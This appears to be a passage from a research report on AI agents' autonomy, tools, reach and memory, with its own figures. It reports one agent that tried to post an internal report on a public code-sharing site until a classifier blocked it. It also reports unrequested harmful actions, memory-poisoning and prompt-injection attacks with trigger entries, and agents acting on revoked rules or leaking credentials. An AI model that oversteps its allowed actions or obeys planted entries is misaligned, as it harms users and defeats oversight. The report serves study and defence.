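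A high approval rate alone doesn't prove much, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers carry out a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

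Auto mode's classifier, the software that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also making the case for a product change. Willison, an independent software blogger, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but notes that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

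Data from real use point the same way, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

There is decent evidence that people still supervise agents, but focus more on plans than on individual actions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

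However, reviewing a plan can't catch what an agent improvises later. In one case at Anthropic, when Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, but a person who had checked only the plan would probably have had no warning.

Interruptions are also much rarer than the approvals they replace. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, or about one in eleven. Claude takes around ten actions per turn on average, so they interrupt roughly once every 110 actions. That might be enough if they are watching the rest of the time, but no one can tell from usage logs whether they are.

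Both interpretations seem partly right. Step-by-step approval was already a weak check, and replacing it with a good classifier probably loses little. But Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether. In those sessions nothing replaces the approvals, so safety depends on the user watching the agent or keeping it away from anything valuable.

### The deployment overhang

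Anthropic concluded in February that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. They should have jumped with each release if people already gave each model all the autonomy it could handle, so the smooth growth suggests that users were building trust or setting more ambitious tasks. This is reasonable evidence that model ability wasn't the only factor, but it doesn't show how large the overhang is. Users may also take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

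Anthropic also compared its 99.9th percentile turn, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but warned that the two are not directly comparable. The horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. An agent working seven times faster than a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, and the gap would disappear. A 50% success rate is also too low for most people to leave an agent alone with anything important.

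*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) compares groups of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one week of June 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% never ran more than one at once, and almost 29% ran five or more at some point. Such a large difference is hard to explain by the models' ability alone. But OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and know the models unusually well, so outsiders might not get the same results by working the same way.

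In September, however, OpenAI reported that over half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Many of those tasks would presumably have failed without it. The overhang therefore seems more likely for short, routine work than for tasks that take a person most of a day.

### Did the trend continue through 2026?

Automatic approval became more common. By June, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to allow almost anything. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, but initially left it optional for large enterprises. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. In auto mode, a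 classifier can block the agent's actions, and the agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode, called Auto-review.

Agents also needed less help. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% in March to 35%. Users were also requesting longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May about a quarter of individual Codex users had requested at least one task that would take a person over eight hours.

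Total running time rose among the heaviest users. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Johnston and colleagues found that employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, up nearly 88% since early April. Outside the company, running time at the 99th percentile rose by about 25% among organisational users and 50% among individuals. These totals add together agents running in parallel, so 71 hours could mean three agents working around the clock or dozens of short jobs. They don't show how long any agent ran unattended.

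The amount of work agents do limits how closely people can watch them. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who did nothing but watch would have to follow about three agents at once.

None of these figures extends Anthropic's series on the longest turns, which was falling slightly when it ended in February. The available data also leave out much of the least supervised work. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of Claude Code's activity, and Johnston and colleagues excluded agents run from batch scripts. In both cases, the agent may work with no person present.

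## Which tools do agents have, and what can they change?

An agent's tools limit what it can do, even when nobody is watching it. Developers have published many tools since late 2024, and users increasingly install tools that can change things rather than only read data. Most of this growth is in software development, where people can undo many mistakes. Agents have also started to make payments and run laboratory equipment, but the evidence on these uses is thinner and comes mostly from small trials.

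### What happens in a tool call

Agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that each offer one or more tools. For instance, a server might connect to a wholesaler's accounting system. According to the MCP documentation (2026), the application that runs the agent requests a list of tools from each server. The list includes each tool's name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and the inputs it needs. The application combines the lists and gives them to the model.

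The documentation's example is a weather tool. The model requests it by its exact name, with inputs such as "San Francisco" for the location, and the application passes the request to the right server. The server's code carries out the request, using whatever account its operator has given it, and the application returns the answer to the model.

A shared standard avoids a lot of duplicated work. Without one, connecting 5 agent applications to 20 services could take 100 separate connectors. With MCP, each application and each service has to support the standard only once, for a total of 25 pieces of software. One remote server can also serve many agents, so the wholesaler could switch to another company's model and keep the same tools.

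An agent's tools can change while it is working. If a server's operator adds a tool, the server can notify any application subscribed to such changes, and the application then updates the model's list of tools. The wholesaler's agent could therefore gain an ability without anyone at the wholesaler deciding to grant it.

A tool can also stop partway through a call to ask the user for confirmation. In the July 2026 release post for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the database company Supabase welcomed this as a way to check with the user before running a query that would delete data. But MCP doesn't require servers to include such a check. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that MCP defines how to offer and call a tool but does not establish that the tool is safe or its server trustworthy.

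Developers have adopted the standard quickly. In December 2025, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2025) counted 97 million monthly downloads of the kits for building MCP software. By July 2026 the figure had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An automated build can download the same kit many times, so these figures are better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

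### Reading, reasoning and acting

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Stein also separates narrow tools, which work in one constrained setting, from general ones, which give an agent access to a broad environment such as the whole web or a whole computer.

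| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Search for event tickets | Work through biomedical questions | Send cryptocurrency |
| General | Search the internet | Check any website's accessibility | Operate a computer with mouse clicks |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own labels for similar distinctions. A server's developer can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside parties. If a tool has no labels, the application should assume the worst on all four. MCP's maintainers (March 2026) stress that the labels are only hints, since a dishonest developer could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. They recommend network controls or sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) where an organisation needs a guarantee.

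One general action tool can add more reach than many narrow ones. The wholesaler's paying agent has a narrow bank-transfer tool that takes a supplier, an amount and an invoice number. The wholesaler can set the tool to reject any supplier that isn't in the database and any amount over $5,000. Ten more tools like this, for jobs such as reordering packaging or filing delivery notes, would add ten well-defined actions.

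Now suppose the wholesaler adds a browser with the clerk's logins. This adds only one tool, but the agent can now do almost anything the clerk could do with those logins, such as adding a new payee, cancelling the insurance or accepting a supplier's new terms. It can also pay through the bank's website, where the $5,000 limit doesn't apply because it was part of the transfer tool. Zhu and Cai warn that control through the screen can become a way around the checks on narrower tools.

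Most of the added reach comes from the logins. Without them, the browser could read public pages and fill in public forms but could not access the firm's money. To work out an agent's reach, an auditor would therefore need to know both which tools it has and which accounts those tools can use.

General tools also make an agent's possible actions hard to list. For older automation such as trading bots, an observer could mostly list the permitted actions and likely failures at design time. Tang and Saadé (2026) argue in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that nobody can list them all for today's agents. That seems right for an agent with a browser or a code runner, but the paying agent would still have few possible actions if it had only narrow tools.

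### What 177,436 public tools show

The best data on agents' tools come from Stein, who tracked public MCP servers from November 2024, when Anthropic released the standard, to February 2026. Stein found 73,338 candidates on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein then removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that weren't working servers or didn't clearly describe their tools. This left 19,388 servers with a total of 177,436 tools.

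Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the tools from their descriptions. To check its classifications, 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and 72% of the time on whether a server was narrow or general.

Stein estimated use from monthly download counts in the two main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools, had download data.

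| Measure | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same, for servers from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General tools' share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| New servers built with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

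Stein attributes the shift towards action mainly to general tools for operating browsers and computers, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. General servers stayed at about 21% of those published, but people increasingly installed them. Action tools make up only 36% of published tools but most of the downloads. The number of downloads of read-only tools didn't fall, because total downloads grew so much.

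Action tools' share of use probably rose, but the size of the increase, from 27% to 65%, is less certain. Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Installing a browser server with separate tools for clicking, typing and scrolling therefore adds several uses of action tools, even if the agent never calls most of them. Part of the increase may come from popular servers that have many action tools. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, so the data can't show when an older server gained the ability to act.

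Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service accounted for 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads. Actual use is probably less concentrated in IT. On Smithery, which counts uses instead of downloads, IT tools accounted for about 80% of uses. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, software engineering accounted for nearly half. That sample covers only one company's models, but it measures use directly, which download counts do not.

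Agents now help to build many of the tools that other agents use. Stein looked for traces of AI help in each server's project history, such as a coding agent credited as co-author or a settings file for one. The share of new servers with such traces in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Claude Code accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers. The method misses unlabelled help, and it counts a server as AI-assisted even if the only trace is a settings file, so it gives little indication of how much of the work the agent did. Stein notes that tool-building no longer depends as heavily on human labour, and that public data will become much less useful if agents start writing their own tools as they need them.

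Download counts don't measure how often agents use a server. A developer may install one and try it once, or have an agent call it thousands of times. Stein suggests that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are piloting. They also exclude the ready-made connectors in chat apps and many servers that run remotely. Private servers are another large gap. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, reports that company teams connect agents every day to Salesforce customer records, Jira project trackers and internal wikis. The public data don't cover these systems, where an agent's actions could affect a whole business.

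### How far an action reaches

Environmental reach, which is distinct from the number of tools, depends on how many systems an action affects, how high the stakes are, and whether anyone can undo the action. The four actions below differ on all three.

| Action | What it touches | Stakes | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Usually one project | Low for a draft, high for a live system's settings | Usually, if there is an earlier version |
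| Send an email | The recipient, and anyone who gets it next | From trivial to a leak of customer data | No, though the sender can send a correction |
| Make a payment | Two accounts and the firm's books | The amount, plus any missed obligation | Sometimes, with help from the bank or the recipient |
| Move a robot arm | Equipment, materials and people nearby | From a spilled sample to an injury | Often not |

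The same tool can score very differently depending on where the agent uses it. If the agent that pays suppliers misspells a word in its notes, the edit harms nobody. If it changes one digit of a bank account number in the supplier database, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account. Correcting the number takes seconds but doesn't recover the money already sent, so how reversible an action is also depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake.

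Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest adding speed, scale and thresholds for reversibility to their efficacy scale. These additions would help in assessing the payment agent, which can send three hundred wrong payments before a clerk could check the first few.

Stein estimated stakes by matching tools to occupations and scoring each occupation with a US government survey, which asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or money. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more action tools than expected for such a high-stakes field. Stein also found tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones. But tools for high-stakes occupations typically do the less consequential tasks in those jobs. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.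 The score applies to a whole occupation, so an accountant's bank transfer and calendar entry get the same score.

In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. But long software jobs with many small edits dominate that 0.8% average. An agent that looks up an order, drafts a reply and emails the customer makes one irreversible call in three. The share of tasks with at least one irreversible action could therefore be far higher than 0.8%, but it can't be calculated from data on separate calls.

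The riskier groups of tool calls included moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory and retrieving patients' medical records. Anthropic also found agents trading cryptocurrency with little human direction. It could not tell whether such actions were real or simulated.

### Computer use

Agents' reach has grown fastest in software development. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. More recently, agents have become much better at operating ordinary desktop programs, which extends their reach to work that has no purpose-built tool.

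OSWorld, a widely used test from 2024, has 369 tasks on a real desktop. People completed about 72% of them and the best model about 12%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best agents exceeded 85% on a revised version of the test. In November, *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) reported a score of 88.6% for a model that specialises in computer use.

A better model can increase an agent's reach even if its tools and permissions stay the same. An agent with a browser and a clerk's logins is a limited threat if it usually clicks the wrong button. With a newer model that uses the browser reliably, the same agent has practical control of the clerk's accounts.

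Longer jobs are still much harder. The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark has 108 workflows that take a person about 1.6 hours at the median and an agent about 318 tool calls. In June, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reported that the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them and averaged 54.8% with partial credit. Agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through and skipped checks.

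Scores have risen since June. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% for full completion and 77.9% with partial credit, though Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading, so the comparison is rough. Agents are also faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% with partial credit at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional workflows, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%.

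The gap between full and partial scores matters more on live accounts than in a test that resets afterwards. An agent that pays an invoice but fails to record the payment has done most of the job, but it may pay the same invoice again the next day.

### Payments, laboratories and robots

Stein counted 47 public servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase roughly matched the 36-fold growth in the number of public tools over the same period. The count shows that developers expect agents to pay for things, but it doesn't measure how much money agents move. Stein also found a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payments, which worry regulators partly because they offer fewer ways to reverse a mistake.

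An agent that can make payments can also hire people. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where an agent can use MCP to search for people, post a paid job, check evidence that the work was done and release payment. In February 2026, researchers examined 303 jobs on the site and attributed 99 to automated channels. The posted jobs included credential fraud and impersonation. People may have written many of the 99 and used software only to post them, and the evidence comes from one small site. Still, by hiring people, a purely digital agent can affect the physical world in ways that a list of its devices would not show.

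Agents can also control equipment directly. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, which does for laboratory and factory devices roughly what MCP does for software. Each device gets a driver with simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature", and a reference file that lists what the agent can adjust and the safety limits. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent coordinated a robotic arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader, and researchers ran dose-response experiments about three times faster than before. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent wrote a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help.

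These are early results that Anthropic and its partners chose to publish, and the agents still needed help from experts. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated the resulting errors as a software bug until researchers explained that the problem was physical. Zhu and Cai conclude that such work shows what agents can do with bounded equipment but doesn't yet support leaving them unattended in open settings.

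Progress with robots has been fast but uneven. In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of employees with no robotics expertise program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot on its own. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, while a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes on average, compared with 181 minutes for the faster team, which had used Claude as an assistant.

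Most of those tasks were software problems, such as reading the camera and detecting the ball. Claude could move the robot behind the ball but could not control the ball well enough to knock it back to the starting point. People managed that by hand after some practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct the next push.

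## What do agents remember, and how long do errors last?

The best memory systems for agents now correctly answer about 95% of questions on past conversations. Agents do much worse when they have to act on what they remember, especially if a fact has changed since they stored it. A single wrong entry in memory can cause the same mistake in many later tasks.

### Four places to keep information

The context window holds the agent's instructions, recent messages and tool results. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) calls this working memory. It disappears when the session ends unless the harness saves it.

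When the context window fills up, many harnesses have the model replace older material with a summary. Repeated summaries tend to lose details that rarely come up, even important ones. In a hypothetical example from Du, an agent handles 50 interactions a day, and after a week its history has been summarised at least three times. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly might survive the first summary but disappear by the third.

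A searchable store keeps entries outside the context window and fetches a few when they seem relevant. Many stores turn each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then return the entries closest to the current request. This works with millions of entries, but the most similar entry isn't always the most useful. To answer "Why did that crash?", an agent may need an error log from two sessions ago that looks nothing like the question.

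Agents also write notes and skills for themselves. A note might record that a supplier always invoices in euros, while a skill is a saved procedure, sometimes working code, that the agent can run again. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, keeps its memory in text files that it reads and edits directly. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors in its stored sessions can persist after the original conversation ends and affect other channels or users.

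### From writing an entry to acting on it

Suppose a supplier emails the wholesaler's paying agent in March to offer a 2% discount for payment within ten days. The agent writes an entry with the supplier's name and the terms. When the supplier sends an invoice in May, the harness searches the store, finds the entry and adds it to the context, and the model deducts 2% and pays early. The agent may then write another entry about how the payment went, which could influence the next payment.

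*MEMAUDIT* (2026) distinguishes three ways an agent's memory can fail. The agent may write the wrong entry, such as an incorrect discount of 20%, the search may miss a good entry, or the model may not use the entry it receives. All three lead to a wrong payment, so the outcome alone doesn't show which part to fix.

*DyadMem* (2026) tested 20 models. When given the right memories, they answered between 79% and 96% of questions correctly. When they had to build and search the memory themselves, proprietary models averaged 57% and open-weight models (which anyone can download) averaged 48%. The open-weight models were particularly weak at writing to memory, capturing only about 15% of the information they should have stored.

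### What memory adds

Without memory, an agent that maintains a large program has to relearn the program's layout each session and may retry a fix that already crashed it. A few notes can prevent both. Memory also lets an agent learn preferences. If a user corrects the date format three times, the agent can store a rule that this user puts the day first.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured how much memory helps agents in simulated customer support, IT and personal assistance. For example, a customer might agree to a partial refund but tell the agent not to process it yet, then ask for it in a later session without repeating the amount. Agents without memory completed none of these tasks. With memory, they completed 55% to 100% of the simplest ones, depending on the memory design and the type of work. Even simple memory systems can therefore carry work across sessions.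 How often real work depends on earlier sessions remains unknown from this experiment, because its tasks were designed so that details like the refund amount appeared nowhere else. In customer support, storing short facts cost about half as much per session as rereading every past conversation.

### Recall is easier than use

Older memory tests mostly consist of questions about past conversations, and the best systems have nearly solved them. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports that its own system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, two of these tests.

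Newer tests are closer to an agent's real work. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 451 questions about customised websites, which a memory system must answer from records of up to 500 earlier agent runs. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model notices that a memory is out of date. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work and, months later, a broken leg. The assistant should no longer plan a bike commute for that week, even though the second message doesn't mention cycling. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links tasks across sessions, such as buying a camera in one and a lens that fits it in another.

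| What the test requires | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall facts from past conversations | *Agent Zero Memory* | 94% to 96% |
| Answer questions from past agent runs | Wu and colleagues | 72.5% for the best system, 48.5% for the best simple search, about 1% without memory |
| Notice that a memory is out of date | Chao and colleagues | 55.2% for the best model |
| Complete linked tasks across sessions | He and colleagues | 9% to 20%, depending on the system |

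The scores in the last row partly reflect how hard the tasks were. Some required research-level mathematics, and no system completed any of the group travel plans, which had 30 slots per traveller. He and colleagues also mostly used models from 2025, so current agents would probably do better. But they found that systems with nearly perfect recall scores could still do badly on linked tasks, which makes recall tests a poor guide to how an agent will behave.

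Mishra and Mishra found a more specific gap between recalling a fact and using it. In some of their tasks, a fact changed between sessions. Agents with a searchable store retrieved the latest value in 55 cases but acted on it in only 30. The search often returned the old and new values together without showing which was newer. Designs that replaced the old value succeeded in 70% to 100% of these tasks. Most of the runs used small, older models, but a check with Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

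### How long a false entry lasts

The damage a false memory entry does depends on how often the agent retrieves it and how likely the entry is to be removed. If the agent retrieves the entry in a share q of tasks, and the chance of removal after each task is r, then on average the entry lasts 1/r tasks and affects q/r tasks.

Suppose the paying agent has stored the wrong account number for a supplier that sends a fifth of all invoices, and so retrieves this entry in 20% of its tasks. If the entry has a 1% chance of being removed after each task, it lasts 100 tasks on average and affects 20 of them. With a 10% chance, it lasts 10 tasks on average and affects 2. At 300 invoices a month, the 1% chance leads to about 20 wrong payments in 10 days.

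Some entries last much longer than the average. With a 1% chance of removal per task, about half remain after 69 tasks and 13% after 200.

The removal rate may also depend on how often the agent uses a wrong entry, because people often notice an error only when it causes a visible mistake. If each use has a 5% chance of leading to removal, the entry affects 20 tasks on average, however often the agent retrieves it. An entry that the agent retrieves in 20% of tasks would last about 100 tasks, and one retrieved in 1% would last about 2,000. Errors in rarely used entries, such as emergency procedures, could therefore last for years.

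The agent may also copy the error into new entries. If each affected task has a 2.5% chance of producing another false entry like the first, the average number of affected tasks doubles from 20 to 40. At 5%, each false entry produces one more on average, and the expected total grows without limit. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) infers that developers must check copies, summaries and derived rules separately, because deleting the original entry may not remove its influence.

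There is little evidence on removal rates. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested whether agents forget information on request. One setup, which gave GPT-5.6 Luna the full history, scored only 26.8% for forgetting. That score is not a removal rate, and a system that can delete individual entries may do better. But it suggests that telling an agent to forget something is a poor substitute for letting users inspect and delete the entry.

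### False and planted entries

An agent can create false memory entries from accurate material. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it had solved without memory, and had it update its stored lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved all 19, so the repeated rewriting seems to have caused the decline.

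Chance alone would produce some drop, because the researchers picked puzzles the model had already solved. But ten runs on a broader set of 33 puzzles also showed a decline, from 58.5% to 38.5% on average.

Newer models that managed their own memory improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 went from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. Agents that could keep raw records of past puzzles were about twice as accurate as those that had to turn everything into general lessons.

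Attackers can also plant false entries in an agent's memory. Shen, Toyoda and Leung review several such attacks in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026). In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted entries that an agent would retrieve only when a request contained a certain trigger. Some later attacks needed no direct access to that memory, because the agent wrote the harmful entry itself during an ordinary interaction.

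These attacks extend prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. An ordinary injection stops working when the session ends, but a planted entry can return in later tasks that are otherwise harmless. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites such attacks with high success rates against leading agents. However, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cautions that these findings don't show how common the problem is in deployed systems.

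### Permissions that have expired

A correct memory entry can become dangerous when the rules change. Many memory systems keep outdated rules as a record and mark them as revoked. Shen and colleagues tested whether five of these systems stop revoked rules from reaching the agent.

In one scenario, an old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and a new policy did not. The researchers stored both policies, asked the agent an ordinary question about the release, and had it choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran nine such scenarios with nine models.

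Two systems returned the revoked rule along with its replacement, though one of them, mem0, did so only after the researchers switched off its default filter. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The rate ranged from 15% to 60% across models, and the most capable models weren't reliably safer.

The problem lay mostly in the memory systems, which ranked the old rule first, probably because its wording was more absolute. The agent saw only the text of each rule, without a date or a revocation mark. A careful person could not have told which rule was current either, though a person might have asked. Filtering out revoked rules before the agent read them eliminated unsafe actions. Telling the model to disregard outdated rules only reduced the rate of unsafe actions to 37.2%.

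That filter works only if the system has recorded that the rule was revoked. When the researchers supplied the policies as ordinary text, three of the five systems never recorded the revocation, one recorded it in four of the nine scenarios, and one in six. One of the latter two, Zep, doesn't pass its revocation marks on to the application, and its agents still acted unsafely in 45% of trials. Organisations often announce new rules in emails and meeting notes, so this version of the test is probably closer to everyday use.

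### Gradual change as experience accumulates

An agent's behaviour can also get worse without any attack or obviously false memory entry. This is hard to measure because the agent's work changes over time too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an email agent on a real mailbox from the American energy company Enron, dating from the period before its collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an agent without memory, as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

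To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved copies of an agent's memory at regular intervals and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the agent committed it with memory but not without memory, and they could trace the violation to a retrieved entry.

One study tested eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 interactions. Violation rates rose to between 30% and 50% with designs that searched widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with a design that kept only recent material. In one case, two emails listed severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees. The agent summarized these as a general range, then promised a third employee £20,000.

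These percentages overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers chose requests that had caused a violation in a pilot run. Violation rates were lower on randomly chosen requests but still rose as memory grew, so the upward trend is better supported than the percentages themselves.

The same study tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, on 20 programming workflows. In each, one of the agent's own earlier notes would lead it to expose passwords or other credentials if it followed the note uncritically. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. Exposures became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. With GPT-5.4, the rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw. The researchers suggest that the extra material diluted the agent's attention and made handling credentials seem routine. The sample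 was small, however, and a rate of 10% represents only about two workflows.

Remembered preferences can also affect unrelated work. A manager who tells an agent to keep travel costs down might not want it to also choose the cheapest fire insurance. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 105 similar scenarios. Irrelevant preferences distorted the models' tool inputs at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke the effect, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

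### How much do agents retain?

Memory seems to be the least well measured of the five features. Tests measure how well agents recall information, but provide little data on how many entries deployed agents hold, how long they keep them or how often someone corrects one. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes memory evaluation as fragmented and calls for tests of whether agents write and update entries correctly. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works and found that researchers focus more on storing and retrieving information than on governing, repairing or discarding it.

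The length of the histories in memory tests gives a rough indication of how agent memory has grown. LoCoMo (2024) has about 16,000 tokens per history, LongMemEval (2025) has between 115,000 and 1.5 million, and LongMemEval-V2 (2026) has up to 115 million, about 7,000 times as many as LoCoMo. But this growth reflects what researchers think is worth testing, and many deployed agents may keep only a few pages of notes.

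## Do the five features grow together in the same agents?

Each feature can grow across the industry without any single agent gaining all five. There is decent direct evidence that autonomy and chain length go together in coding agents, but little evidence on the other combinations. People also seem to give agents the most autonomy where mistakes matter least, which makes agents with both high autonomy and high reach less likely.

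### Five averages and one combination

Suppose 20% of 1,000 agents are high on each feature. If the features are independent, the expected number of agents high on all five is 1,000 × 0.2⁵, or 0.32, so there is probably no such agent. If the same agents are high on all five features, there are 200. A survey that reported only the five averages would give identical results in both cases.

The type of product can also link the features. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 agents are coding agents, each with an 80% chance of being high on any given feature, and the other 750 are high on none. On average, 20% of all agents are still high on each feature, but about 82 are now high on all five, even though the features are independent among the coding agents.

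Agents that are high on all five features can also become common without any link between the features. If the features are independent and the share of agents high on each one triples from 20% to 60%, the expected number high on all five rises 243-fold, from 0.32 to 78 per 1,000 agents. The danger depends mostly on how many such agents there are, whatever produced them. But estimating that number from the separate trend in each feature requires knowing how strongly the features are linked.

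### Reasons to expect joint growth

Better models are the most obvious common cause. *From Thinker to Society (2026)* asserts that an agent's autonomy and potential impact increase as each component improves, but offers no measurements. According to Stein, how complex a goal an agent can pursue depends on its model, context window and memory system, while its autonomy depends on how someone configures it, and its tools determine which actions it can take. On this account, a better model mainly affects chain length.

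Existing products support Stein's account. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, yet their autonomy ranged from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. If the model largely determined autonomy, products built on such similar models would probably differ less.

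Each feature can also make the others more useful. *AI Agents and Memory*, from the American think tank New America, points out that agents rely on memory to carry context between sessions and on credentials to get into other systems. A notebook of suppliers' payment terms helps the paying agent, which can act on the notes, but is of little use to the wholesaler's drafting agent, which takes three actions and stops.

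Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions gives some evidence that autonomy and chain length grow together. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. Part of this difference probably arises because a user who decides more details has to write more messages, and each message starts a new turn.

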